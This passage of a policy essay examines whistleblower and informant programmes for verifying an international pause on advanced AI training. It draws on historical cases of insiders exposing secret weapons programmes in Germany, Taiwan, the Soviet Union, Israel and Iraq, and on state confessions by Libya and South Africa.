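Researchers who compare ways of verifying AI agreements agree that whistleblower programmes are among the easiest to start. Scher and Thiergart rate them as highly feasible and estimate that governments could design and introduce one in less than a year. Tamper-resistant devices that monitor what chips do, which they consider especially promising, would take two to five years. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, but expect that states could get round technical monitoring until much more research has been done.

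The high rating measures whether governments could set up a programme, not whether it would catch anyone. Scher and Thiergart give the same rating and timescale to letting AI developers report their own test results, which they say provides very little confidence on its own. Their estimates assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call the assumptions behind the ratings very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

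Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research places whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects, and he concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find such projects. He ranks the methods by informally weighing their costs and benefits, so the ranking shows that he expects other methods to do worse, but not how often informants would succeed. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

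These judgements are not independent. Scher wrote or co-wrote three of the five papers discussed here, and Peter Barnett co-wrote both the MIRI draft and the paper by Wasil and colleagues, which credits Baker with the idea of regular in-person meetings. None of the papers reports a trial of the method. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than matching test results from five separate groups would be.

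They do offer good reasons to expect informants to be useful where other methods fail. Scher and Thiergart note that people can report breaches of loosely worded promises, such as a commitment to follow certain safety practices, whereas technical monitoring usually checks narrow claims about chips or models. Baker and colleagues add that if violators learned to train models across thousands of ordinary consumer devices, monitoring AI chips would reveal little, but informants could still help because such a network would probably need many accomplices. Informants could also expose attempts to defeat technical monitoring. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval.

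It is less settled how much cooperation the method needs from the accused state. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowers among "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods, such as satellites, that a country can use without another's permission. A government can indeed offer money and asylum to foreign insiders on its own, though this is the part of the method that looks most like recruiting spies. But Wasil and colleagues also recognise that a determined state could stop its employees from contacting the verifier, or keep a project small and secret. They suggest regular interviews as a remedy for blocked communication. These would make reporting safer, but they need the state's consent, which a government with something to hide has reason to refuse.

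Classifying informants as national technical means could also have legal consequences. Under the MIRI draft, member states promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means. If that phrase included informants, blocking an engineer's message to a foreign government would break the treaty. Scher and colleagues use the phrase for satellite images, intercepted signals and other remote sensing, and protect informants separately.

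Most of the evidence of success in these papers comes from domestic programmes. Wasil and colleagues cite Merrill Lynch, a brokerage that misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. Three whistleblowers helped the SEC obtain a $415 million settlement in 2016 and received 20% of it, $83 million. The SEC could demand records, impose the penalty and pay the informants from the proceeds. An international verifier would need the states it inspects to grant it each of those powers.

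## What happened when insiders exposed secret state programmes

A duty to report one's own government remains mostly a proposal, but individuals from Weimar Germany, Taiwan, the Soviet Union, Israel and Iraq have exposed secret weapons programmes without treaty protection. For each case, a verifier would want to know how many people knew, whether the informant reached safety, who checked the claim, and what changed afterwards.

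### Weimar Germany: prison for a true report

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. The army secretly broke these limits, sometimes with the government's knowledge and sometimes without it, according to *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik* (Tscheu, 2024). The "Black Reichswehr", a hidden force that posed as civilian labour battalions, had an estimated 50,000 to 80,000 men at its height, so tens of thousands of people knew of at least one violation.

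On 12 March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, which Carl von Ossietzky edited, published an article by the aviation expert Walter Kreiser about two disguised air units. One passed as the coastal branch of the airline Lufthansa and the other as a test department for the aircraft maker Albatros. Kreiser wrote that each had 30 to 40 aircraft and that some were at times outside Germany.

On 23 November 1931 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, sentenced Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. Its reasoning is described in a ruling by the present Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1992). A military expert had testified that both units were military, so the judges accepted that the article was essentially true. They convicted Ossietzky because foreign agents and armies could use the article, and because an accusation of breaking the treaty could harm Germany abroad.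 They held that every citizen owed loyalty to his country and could press for obedience to the law only through German institutions. Ossietzky was a journalist, but the same reasoning would have applied at least as strongly to a mechanic from one of the units.

Kreiser's article had already described how little German institutions could do. He wrote that after a member of parliament asked about one of the units, the defence ministry moved it across the airfield and renamed it, to avoid an awkward answer if he asked again. The Allies were also badly placed to act on the article, because their control commission had left Germany in January 1927.

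Ossietzky's daughter later tried to reopen the case, arguing that the French army had already known what the article described. Manfred Messerschmidt, one of her two expert historians, concluded that in March 1929 the Allies knew of serious violations but not of the systematic plans for an air force, and that the article added details. The BGH refused a retrial. It held that foreign knowledge of German rearmament mattered only if it included exactly the facts behind the conviction, and that a legal error by the 1931 judges was not a ground for retrial. She had also pointed out that, from 1926, German decrees punished building military aircraft with a fine or up to three months in prison. Ossietzky was sentenced to 18 months for revealing such aircraft.

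Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served about seven months before an amnesty freed him in December 1932, but the Nazis arrested him two months later. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment. The secret rearmament continued, and Hitler's government announced an air force in 1935.

Tscheu notes that German law no longer treats facts as state secrets if they violate agreed arms limits and the government is hiding them from its treaty partners. But the criminal code still punishes anyone who gives such information to a foreign power, if doing so seriously endangers Germany's external security. A researcher could therefore publish evidence of a secret AI project more safely than she could send it to a verifier that shares its reports with other governments. A pause treaty could require every member to adopt a rule like Germany's, but a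 pause law would also need to protect reports to the verifier explicitly.

Other informants faced murder instead of prison. In the early 1920s, right-wing paramilitaries killed people they suspected of betraying hidden weapons, including some of their own members. Brenner (2000), in *Feme Murder*, puts the death squads' victims between 1920 and 1923 at a few dozen, while other estimates run into the hundreds, partly because some include assassinations of politicians. Brenner describes many officials as tolerating or even favouring the killings, and quotes a story in which a worried politician told the head of the Munich police, Ernst Pöhner, that political murder organisations existed. Pöhner replied that he knew, "but there are too few of them". The courts convicted few of the killers.

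One victim was Maria Sandmayr, a 19-year-old maid. Merl's *In Vehmic Courts*, a feature for an American radio station, describes how two teenagers found her body in a forest in southern Germany on 6 October 1920, with a note accusing her of betraying the fatherland. She had seen a store of weapons at a country house and wanted to report it under a new disarmament law. She reportedly went by mistake to the printer named on the official poster, and he alerted the local militia. The law asked citizens to report weapons but gave them no safe and obvious place to do so, and in Bavaria the police might have been no safer than the printer.

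### Taiwan: an informant with a powerful protector

Taiwan began a nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and continued it after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The following year, its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research bought a heavy-water reactor from Canada, a type well suited to making plutonium for bombs. The United States grew suspicious in the 1970s. In September 1976 Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised that Taiwan would not extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, but weapons research continued.

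Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel, was the institute's deputy director. The CIA had recruited him, and he reported to it for several years while he worked at the institute. In January 1988 the agency brought him, his wife and their three children to the United States, where the government gave him a protected identity. Taiwan's military issued a warrant for his arrest, which lapsed in 2000.

It is unclear how many others knew. The institute had a large staff and a real civilian programme, so many employees may have had no reason to suspect anything. Chang's position mattered more than the size of the workforce, because a deputy director could explain what separate pieces of research were for. A reactor technician could have confirmed how the reactor was running, but probably not that the government wanted a bomb.

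The United States could check his account against its other intelligence, and the IAEA still inspected Taiwan's reactors, though Taiwan had lost its membership in 1971. Washington did not need to convince a court or an international council, and within weeks it demanded that Taiwan end the programme. Taiwan shut the reactor down that year.

Chiang, by then president, died a few days after Chang left. The new president, Lee Teng-hui, had less personal stake in the project, which may have made it easier for him to agree. He also had little choice, because Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons, nuclear fuel and any hope of help against a Chinese attack. In the formula for deterrence, F was the loss of its only major protector, and that protection was probably worth more to Taiwan than a small nuclear arsenal.

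The research had continued despite the 1976 promise, so the informant was valuable partly for showing that an earlier settlement had failed. A verifier could likewise keep in touch with insiders after a violator agrees to stop, so that they can report if the agreement fails.

### The Soviet Union: many insiders and a long silence

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty came into force in 1975. It bans developing and producing biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. In April 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories that developed such weapons. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people.

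An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and several Western scientists found this plausible. Evidence available abroad did not settle the question, and foreign researchers could not investigate in the city until 1992, when the pattern of deaths showed that the spores had spread through the air.

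Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to France. He told British intelligence that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. By then the programme had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years, and nobody with his knowledge had come forward before.

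Grimes's method can also be applied to Biopreparat. If 30,000 people kept the secret for 14.5 years, with an even chance that one of them would have exposed it by then, the rate is about 0.0000016 leaks per person per year, less than half the rate Grimes calculated for PRISM. At that rate, a six-month project with 2,000 insiders would have a 0.16% chance of exposure. As with PRISM, many of the employees may have known only about a legitimate vaccine or a single piece of equipment, so the rate among people who understood the purpose was presumably higher. It would have to be hundreds of times higher than 0.0000016 to give a good chance of exposing a six-month project.

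Most insiders also had none of the outlets open to an American, and few could travel. Pasechnik was senior enough to take a trip to the West, an opportunity his staff lacked. The Soviet rate may therefore be a poor guide to a secret American project, but a better one to a project in a closed state.

Britain and the United States did not publish Pasechnik's account at first. Their ambassadors confronted the Soviet government privately in May 1990, and a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The Soviet hosts cleaned laboratories beforehand and kept the team out of some rooms, but the team still left convinced that the programme was offensive. Inspectors can learn something even from being kept out of a room if an informant has told them what it was used for.

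Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, helped organise that deception as Biopreparat's first deputy director. In December 1991 he saw abandoned facilities but no sign of an active weapons programme on a return visit to the United States. He later wrote that Soviet officials had justified their work by insisting that the Americans were doing the same, and that the trip destroyed this belief. He left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, although other specialists doubt some of his more dramatic claims about new weapons.

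This suggests that mutual inspection under a pause could weaken loyalty within a secret project, apart from any violations it finds. If a government tells the project's staff that a rival is cheating too, a visit to the rival's data centres could show them otherwise. This would work only if the rival really was complying and the visitors included project staff or colleagues they trusted.

The two defections did not end the programme quickly. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, banned the work in 1992, and in September that year Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow further visits. These visits tapered off within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to the other two countries. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which took away most of Biopreparat's money, probably shrank the programme more than the defections did. Unlike Taiwan,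 the Soviet Union and Russia did not depend for their defence on the countries that took in the informants.

### Israel: a disclosure with no treaty behind it

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985, secretly took photographs inside an underground plant that separated plutonium. In 1986 he brought them to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper reported that only about 150 of the centre's 2,700 employees could enter the plant.

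The *Sunday Times* asked nuclear scientists to question Mordechai Vanunu and examine his photographs of Israel's secret nuclear weapons plant. During the several weeks this took, an agent of Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, befriended him in London. She persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. He was already a prisoner when the newspaper published his story on 5 October 1986. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage behind closed doors and sentenced him to 18 years. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has stopped him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

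Scientists carefully checked Vanunu's account for the Sunday Times and concluded that Israel could have built between 100 and 200 warheads, well above most earlier estimates. But the newspaper couldn't protect him while they checked. An informant who reports a secret AI project to a foreign verifier would face a similar risk while her claim is checked. If the verifier grants asylum only after confirming the claim, she would be exposed when the violator has most reason to silence her. The verifier could instead offer temporary protection at once and make permanent residence depend on whether the claim is confirmed.

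Vanunu's disclosure had no effect on Israel's nuclear programme. Israel had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not revealed a breach, and the IAEA had no right to inspect the building. The United States had tolerated the programme since the late 1960s. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. A secret training run in a country that had refused to join a pause agreement would present the same problem, because an informant could prove that the run existed but the verifier would still have no power to act.

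The estimated leak rate at Dimona also depends on who is counted as an insider. If 150 people knew about the plant for 20 years, Grimes's method gives about 0.00023 leaks per person per year, nearly 150 times the Soviet figure and close to his estimate for the FBI's forensic work. If all 2,700 employees knew, the rate falls to 0.000013. Even at the higher rate, a six-month project with 2,000 insiders would have only about a 21% chance of exposure.

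### Iraq: a true informant and a false one

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the country. UNSCOM had wider powers than the inspectors in any of the other cases, yet Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from it for four years.

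UNSCOM had begun to uncover Iraq's biological weapons programme before any defector helped. Its inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrient used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan on 8 August. The Iraqi government didn't know how much he had revealed or would reveal, just as a cartel member doesn't know what a partner who misses a meeting has told the authorities. It invited the inspectors back to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for the concealment and led them to a farm where they found about half a million pages of documents. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Most of this happened before UN officials interviewed Kamel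 on 22 August.

For that to work, the informant must know a great deal and the violator must know that he has defected. If an anonymous technician had reported a single building, the government could have admitted to only that building. A verifier might therefore sometimes gain by letting a state know that a senior person has defected, once his family is safe.

Kamel had fled Iraq after quarrels within the ruling family, and he found little welcome among Iraqi exiles or in Jordan. In February 1996 he returned on a promise of pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days. Asylum provisions for AI informants would need to give them a settled life in a country that wants them, which Kamel did not get by defecting.

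He had also told the UN officials that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons after the Gulf War. The record of this interview stayed confidential until early 2003. Before then, American officials cited his defection as proof that Iraq could deceive inspectors, without mentioning his claim that the weapons had been destroyed. American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, so he appears to have been right on that point too.

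The Security Council tried to get more insiders to talk in November 2002. Resolution 1441 let UN inspectors interview any Iraqi they chose, without government observers, and take the person and their family abroad to do it. This is the closest precedent for the interviews that AI treaty proposals recommend. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and that only 10 had agreed to the UN's terms, 7 of them in the previous week. Nobody had gone abroad for an interview by the time the inspectors left Iraq later that month.

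Scientists had good reasons to refuse. A government that suspected betrayal could punish a scientist's brothers and cousins as well as his wife and children, and the inspectors could hardly evacuate a whole extended family. Blix was also unwilling to force anyone to leave. Some scientists may have had nothing to reveal, but governments that already believed the weapons existed could take a denial as a sign of fear. American officials dismissed Amir al-Saadi, Iraq's liaison with the inspectors, as a liar when he said the weapons were gone.

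Interviews are much better at revealing a violation than at clearing an innocent state. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is cheating and that, if it is, each scientist has a 5% chance of revealing it. If ten scientists report nothing, the estimated chance of cheating falls only to about 37%. Reassuring a suspicious rival would take many more interviews, or interviews with people more likely to talk.

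Meanwhile, the American government was relying on an informant who had invented his story. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, whom intelligence officers code-named Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories that made biological weapons. Germany passed almost a hundred reports from him to the United States but didn't let American officers question him properly.

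On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claims of an Iraqi defector known as Curveball to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account. Three days later, UN inspectors visited a site that Curveball had described. They found no mobile laboratories, and a wall blocked the route that he said the trucks used. The invasion of Iraq went ahead in March. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had lied.

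The number of his reports made the evidence seem stronger than it was, since nearly all the detail came from him. An independent second witness would have been worth more than another fifty of his reports. He also had an incentive to give the Germans what they wanted, since he was seeking permission to stay. A pause treaty that promised asylum for information would attract some people like him, along with people in real danger. The verifier should therefore question informants itself, count how many separate people support a claim, and inspect the site before any government acts on the report.

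### Comparing the answers

| Case | How many knew | What happened to the informant | Who checked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's secret air units, 1929 | Unclear, but at least the crews and some officials | Ossietzky went to prison; Kreiser fled | A German court, which confirmed the claim and punished it | Rearmament continued |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Unclear | The CIA brought Chang and his family to safety | The United States | Taiwan shut the reactor that year |
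| Soviet Union, 1989 and 1992 | Some of at least 30,000 staff | Pasechnik settled in Britain and Alibek in the United States | British and American visitors, whom their hosts obstructed | Russia banned the work in 1992 but never opened its military laboratories |
| Israel, 1986 | About 150 with access to the plant | Mossad abducted Vanunu; he served 18 years | A newspaper and the scientists it consulted | Nothing |
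| Iraq, 1995 | Unclear | Kamel went home, where his clan killed him | UN inspectors, using documents | Iraq admitted much more |
| Iraq, 1999–2003 | Nobody, as the laboratories did not exist | Al-Janabi stayed in Germany | UN inspectors, but only weeks before the invasion | The false claim helped to justify a war |

Outside pressure explains the results better than the number of people who knew. The United States, Taiwan's protector, demanded an end to the island's programme, and Iraq faced sanctions and inspectors. Nobody with power over Israel wanted to use it, and by 1929 the Allies had largely stopped enforcing the limits on Germany. The number of people who knew does little to explain the results, since Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and lasted for years after the first defection, while Taiwan's programme ended after one deputy director exposed it.

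Rank also affected what happened to informants. Chang, Pasechnik and Alibek held senior posts, could travel, and had information that a foreign intelligence service wanted enough to protect them. Vanunu was a technician and Sandmayr a maid, and neither had a government's protection. Rank did not guarantee safety, as Kamel's fate shows. The largest groups of workers at a hidden data centre, such as electricians and security guards, would be more like Vanunu and Sandmayr than Chang. A pause treaty would have to promise them the protection that intelligence services have mostly reserved for senior defectors.

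None of these disclosures came within months of the programme's start. Biopreparat had existed for 15 years when Pasechnik left, and Israel's plant had run for about 20 when Vanunu spoke. Iraq concealed its biological weapons for four years from inspectors who could go almost anywhere. Such delays matter more for a training run that takes six months than for weapons that take decades to build.

These cases were chosen because they are well known, so they are not a representative sample, and like Grimes's three, they leave out secrets that nobody exposed. They may also leave out successes, because an intelligence service that learns of a violation from an insider may settle it privately and never reveal the source. If Chang had stayed in his post and kept reporting, Taiwan's reactor might have closed with no public sign of an informant. The cases also exclude programmes that governments disclosed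 themselves. They can therefore show how exposure succeeds or fails, but not how often a secret AI project would come to light.

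## Why states are harder to reach than companies

A government that breaks a treaty has no higher authority over it, only other governments, while a company that breaks a pause law is subject to a government. Leniency and informant rewards developed under domestic law and depend on five conditions that courts and police normally ensure. The table compares a developer hiding a forbidden training run in a Californian warehouse with a defence ministry hiding one on its own military base.

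| Premise | Developer in California | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Someone above the violator can punish it and waive the punishment | A regulator can fine it, and prosecutors can grant immunity | Other states can impose sanctions, but none has legal authority over it |
| An informant can reach that authority alive | She can phone a lawyer | She may have to flee, leaving relatives behind |
| Informing is lawful | Usually | It may count as espionage |
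| The authority can check the claim on site | Police can enter with a warrant | Inspectors need the state's permission |
| Proof brings consequences in time | A court can stop the run within days | Other governments negotiate, and the accused state may have a veto |

A reward scheme needs nearly all of these five premises to hold, and leniency needs every one. If each had a 90% chance of holding for a company and a 50% chance for a state, all five would hold about 59% of the time for the company and 3% for the state. The state figure is probably too low, because the premises tend to fail together: a government that jails informants is also likely to turn inspectors away. Still, the calculation shows why a single remedy does little. Raising the informant's chance of reaching safety from 50% to 90% would raise the chance that all five hold only from 3% to 6%.

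### Can anyone offer a state leniency?

An authority can waive only a penalty it would otherwise impose. The UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto such an order. Each would therefore face only the penalties that the other, or its allies, chose to impose without the Council. Most other states are more exposed to sanctions, and two of them, South Africa in 1993 and Libya in 2003, have admitted to secret nuclear programmes.

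Libya's case looks most like a leniency application. Libya had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, then secretly worked on enriching uranium and separating plutonium. In March 2003 Libyan intelligence officials approached their British counterparts and offered to negotiate an end to the country's banned weapons programmes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. The talks stayed secret for nine months. Flynt Leverett, a former White House official, later wrote that Washington had explicitly offered to remove its sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled the programmes.

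Muammar Gaddafi's government publicly renounced the programmes on 19 December 2003, and the head of the IAEA arrived eight days later. In January an American airlift took away about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment. The IAEA's board found in March 2004 that Libya had broken its inspection agreement, but recommended reporting this to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council commended Libya for its cooperation and imposed no penalty for the breach.

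The United States soon rewarded Libya. It lifted most of its sanctions by September 2004, and in May 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and announced that it would take Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Restores Full Diplomatic Relations With Libya* (2006). Good Morning America reported at the time that Washington was also trying to convince Iran and North Korea that they would gain from cooperating.

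It is unclear which threat moved Gaddafi. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq and the October 2003 seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Outside experts gave more weight to years of sanctions and diplomacy. Libya made its approach shortly before the invasion and seven months before the seizure, which supports the experts' view, although an invasion was plainly coming. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University finds enough evidence that sanctions affected Libya's economy and eventually its decision-makers, but notes inconsistencies in the data.

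Libya had already offered to give up its chemical weapons in secret talks in May 1999. American officials insisted that it first settle with the families of those killed in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, and Libya went on to seek more chemical weapons material abroad. An authority that wants confessions should therefore handle them separately from its other disputes with the violator. Libya was also still importing centrifuge parts during the later secret talks, when the ship sailed. Antitrust prosecutors require a leniency applicant to end its part in the cartel, and a verifier would need the same rule.

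South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons only after dismantling them, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had built six bombs. He had ordered an end to the programme soon after taking office in 1989, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors had been checking its uranium since then, but the government had not told them that some of it came from bombs. South Africa had not broken the treaty by building the weapons, because it built them before joining, so there was no penalty to waive. Other governments were already lifting their sanctions because apartheid was ending. The disclosure mainly earned South Africa trust. It kept the enriched uranium under inspection, and in 1995 it joined the group of countries that sets rules for nuclear exports.

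Both cases fit the earlier condition for self-disclosure, since neither government gave up much by confessing. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges and received two. South Africa had built its bombs while Cuban troops were fighting in Angola, and those troops were leaving. A state that expected a secret AI project to give it a lasting military lead would give up much more by confessing.

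### What happened to Libya afterwards

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. The Security Council authorised intervention in March, and NATO aircraft bombed Libya until October, when rebels killed Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry had already called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic" in March, according to PRI (2011), the American radio network. Scott Snyder, a Korea specialist, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the "Libya model" had been "shattered". The Wilson Center's *North Korea's Lesson from Gaddafi* connects Kim Jong Un's reliance on nuclear weapons with his later remark that he had learned "a lesson from the Middle Eastern countries".

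In strict legal terms, the other side kept its bargain, since Washington had promised to lift sanctions and did so. NATO intervened seven years later over attacks on civilians, and nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from a revolt. He had also been far from having a bomb, so keeping the programme probably would not have saved him. North Korea had already rejected the Libyan example and tested a weapon in 2006, five years before he fell. His fall gave it a better argument for that choice.

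A ruler who is considering a confession has no court in which to enforce a promised pardon, so even a small doubt that the promise will be kept can deter him. Suppose a government expects sanctions of $100 billion if others discover its secret project, and puts the chance of discovery at 30%. Staying silent costs it $30 billion on average. If the project is worth $20 billion, confessing in return for a full pardon leaves the government $10 billion better off. But if it also fears that disarming could invite an attack costing $200 billion, a 5% chance of that attack wipes out the gain. A much smaller chance would deter a leader who expects to die in the attack.

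Iran is the current test. The United States and Israel began a war against it on 28 February 2026, and their air campaign led to the killing of its longtime leader, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three lessons from Libya for the war in Iran*. His successor ordered officials to block any export of the country's near-weapons-grade uranium. *Ιράν*, from the Greek news site Enikos, links this refusal to the lesson of Libya. On 28 October mediators proposed that Iran admit UN inspectors in return for sanctions relief, according to International Business Times' *Mediators Gave Iran a Proposal to Avoid Returning to War* (2026). The same day, a senior Iranian official said that a Qatari proposal was "not an offer" and that there would be no flexibility on nuclear policy, according to International Business Times' *Qatar Presented Iran a New Proposal to End the War* (2026). The episode shows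 that such offers are hard to get accepted, but not how much of the difficulty Libya caused, because a government under attack has other reasons to refuse.

A pause treaty could make its offer of leniency more believable by lifting sanctions in stages, some on the day inspectors arrive and others as they finish. The Center on Global Energy Policy argues that sanctions relief must look tangible to governments that may face sanctions later. Security guarantees are harder to make believable. In 2006, Britain promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, but this did not protect the Libyan government from its own people or from NATO.

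The verifier would also have to worry that a confessing state had kept something back. In November 2011, Libya's new authorities reported two stocks of chemical weapons that Gaddafi had never declared, although he had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and admitted its inspectors. A state that confessed to a secret training run could surrender every chip but keep a copy of the model on a drive. Other governments would therefore have reason to keep some sanctions in place, which would make confession less attractive.

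Libya's confession helped prompt another, an effect antitrust prosecutors would recognise. Seven weeks later Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani official whose smuggling network had supplied Libya's centrifuges, admitted that he had helped North Korea and Iran as well as Libya. American intelligence already knew a good deal about the network, but once Libya had opened its files, Khan had little left to protect. States that depend on foreign partners for a secret project have the accomplices that the confession game requires.

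### State secrets and the people left behind

An informant inside a state project usually has to break the law to report it. China's revised anti-espionage law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), defines espionage to include a foreign organisation buying state secrets or other material that bears on national security and interests, and it also covers Chinese citizens who collude in this. If a treaty verifier based abroad paid a Chinese engineer for evidence of a secret cluster, both the verifier and the engineer would fit the definition.

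The law forbids *illegally* providing secrets, so a Chinese statute that authorised reports to the verifier could make them lawful. On a plain reading, the ban on buying secrets has no such qualifier, so an unpaid report would be easier to legalise than a paid one. The same article counts pointing out targets to an enemy as espionage. If a treaty allowed military strikes as a last resort, as the draft by Scher and his co-authors does, a government could accuse any informant who gave an address of pointing out a target.

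American law is no more lenient toward someone who reports a secret Pentagon project to a foreign body. The Espionage Act punishes passing defence information to a foreign government with up to life in prison, and in some cases death. Edward Snowden, who exposed the PRISM programme in 2013, has lived in Russia ever since and still faces charges under that act. An official can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, but both are part of the government that ordered the project.

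Engineers may be even less willing to expose a state's violations if they fear for their families. The US State Department warned in a travel advisory, published in translation by CISTEC (2023), a Japanese body concerned with export controls, that China imposes exit bans without a fair and transparent process. It added that Chinese officials had detained foreigners, including relatives of Chinese citizens involved in legal disputes, on suspicion of national security offences, and that the officials seemed to have wide discretion over what counts as a state secret. The relatives of an engineer who exposed a violation could expect at least as much attention from officials.

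Asylum, even when it extends to the family, protects only people who have reached the country that grants it. An engineer with a spouse, a child, four living parents and parents-in-law, and two siblings who each have a spouse and a child would need to get thirteen people out, including herself. If the state bars any one of them from leaving, it has a hostage. The CIA got Chang Hsien-yi's household of five out of Taiwan, but a verifier with a few hundred inspectors has no intelligence service to do the same. It could instead let her stay in her job and report from there, as Chang did for years, but then it could never reveal how it knew.

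Secure channels have a similar weakness, because they depend on the state sending its staff to private meetings with the verifier. Baker and colleagues think governments might agree to this because a formal whistleblower programme looks more legitimate than espionage. That seems plausible for a government that means to comply and worries about a rogue laboratory. A government that ordered the violation would have to be confident that none of the people it sent would talk before it agreed.

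### When the state pays informants too

Some governments already reward informants for protecting the state rather than exposing its violations. China's Ministry of State Security published rules on 6 June 2022 that let citizens receive money or a certificate for reporting threats to national security. *Reporting suspicious acts will net citizens rewards* (Zhao, 2022) explains that a tip must be specific, new to the authorities and verified, and must help to prevent a crime or punish an offender. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, describes four tiers of payment, from under 10,000 yuan to over 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The scheme was still running at the end of 2025, when *发现危害国家安全的行为,立即打这个电话!* (王, 2025) described the hotline's procedures for Chinese state television.

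| | SEC rewards in the United States | China's rules on national security |
|---|---|---|
| What the informant must supply | Original information, given voluntarily | A specific tip that is new to the authorities |
| When it pays | The case brings sanctions of more than $1 million | The tip checks out and helps to prevent or punish an offence |
| Amount | 10–30% of the money collected | A fixed band, or a certificate |
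| Anonymity | Possible through a lawyer | Possible, but a claimant has to give details that allow identification |
| Protection | Legal remedies against an employer | State protection for informants and close relatives in danger |

A state's rewards for reporting informants closely resemble a verifier's rewards for reporting violations, but the people they are meant to persuade face different risks. A colleague who reports an engineer for contacting a foreign verifier risks nothing, so a few thousand dollars may persuade him. The engineer needs a far larger reward because he could be killed for informing.

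Suppose ten people, including colleagues, neighbours and relatives, could notice that a would-be informant is preparing to talk, and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting her. The chance that at least one does is 26%. If a reward for reporting her doubled each person's chance of doing so, the overall chance would rise to 46%. Large secret projects are hard to hide for the same reason, because each additional person who knows makes it more likely that someone will talk.

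These schemes do attract reports. Beijing's city government began offering up to 500,000 yuan in 2017 and received nearly 5,000 reports within a year, according to *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs*, a CNN story carried by the Oregon station KTVZ. The people it paid ranged from scientific researchers to taxi drivers. The total doesn't measure how many spies were caught. Local schemes also reward reports that have nothing to do with spying. Sixth Tone reports that the first cash reward in the city of Putian, 10,000 yuan, went to a student who had reported an unspecified "reactionary" remark online. An engineer planning to expose a secret project would have to fear colleagues looking for much smaller offences.

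Governments also pay foreigners for intelligence. Taiwan's rules on intelligence awards, the National Security Bureau's *國家情報工作獎勵辦法修正條文*, allow payments to foreigners who help its intelligence work, including by collecting information important to its security. Chinese law treats the same help as espionage when it concerns Chinese secrets. So a government that says a verifier's rewards would pay people to betray their country is objecting to a practice that states accept when it benefits them.

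The charge that rewards amount to recruiting spies still has force. An engineer who would report out of conscience may refuse to look like a hired agent, and her colleagues will find it easier to condemn her. A government could also use the payment to discredit a true report. If Washington alone offered a reward for Chinese secrets, that would be recruitment, even if the treaty called it something else. The charge is weakest if all parties contribute to the fund, the fund pays the same amount to an American who exposes an American project as to a Chinese engineer who exposes a Chinese one, and each country's own law authorises the report.

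### Refused inspections and planted tips

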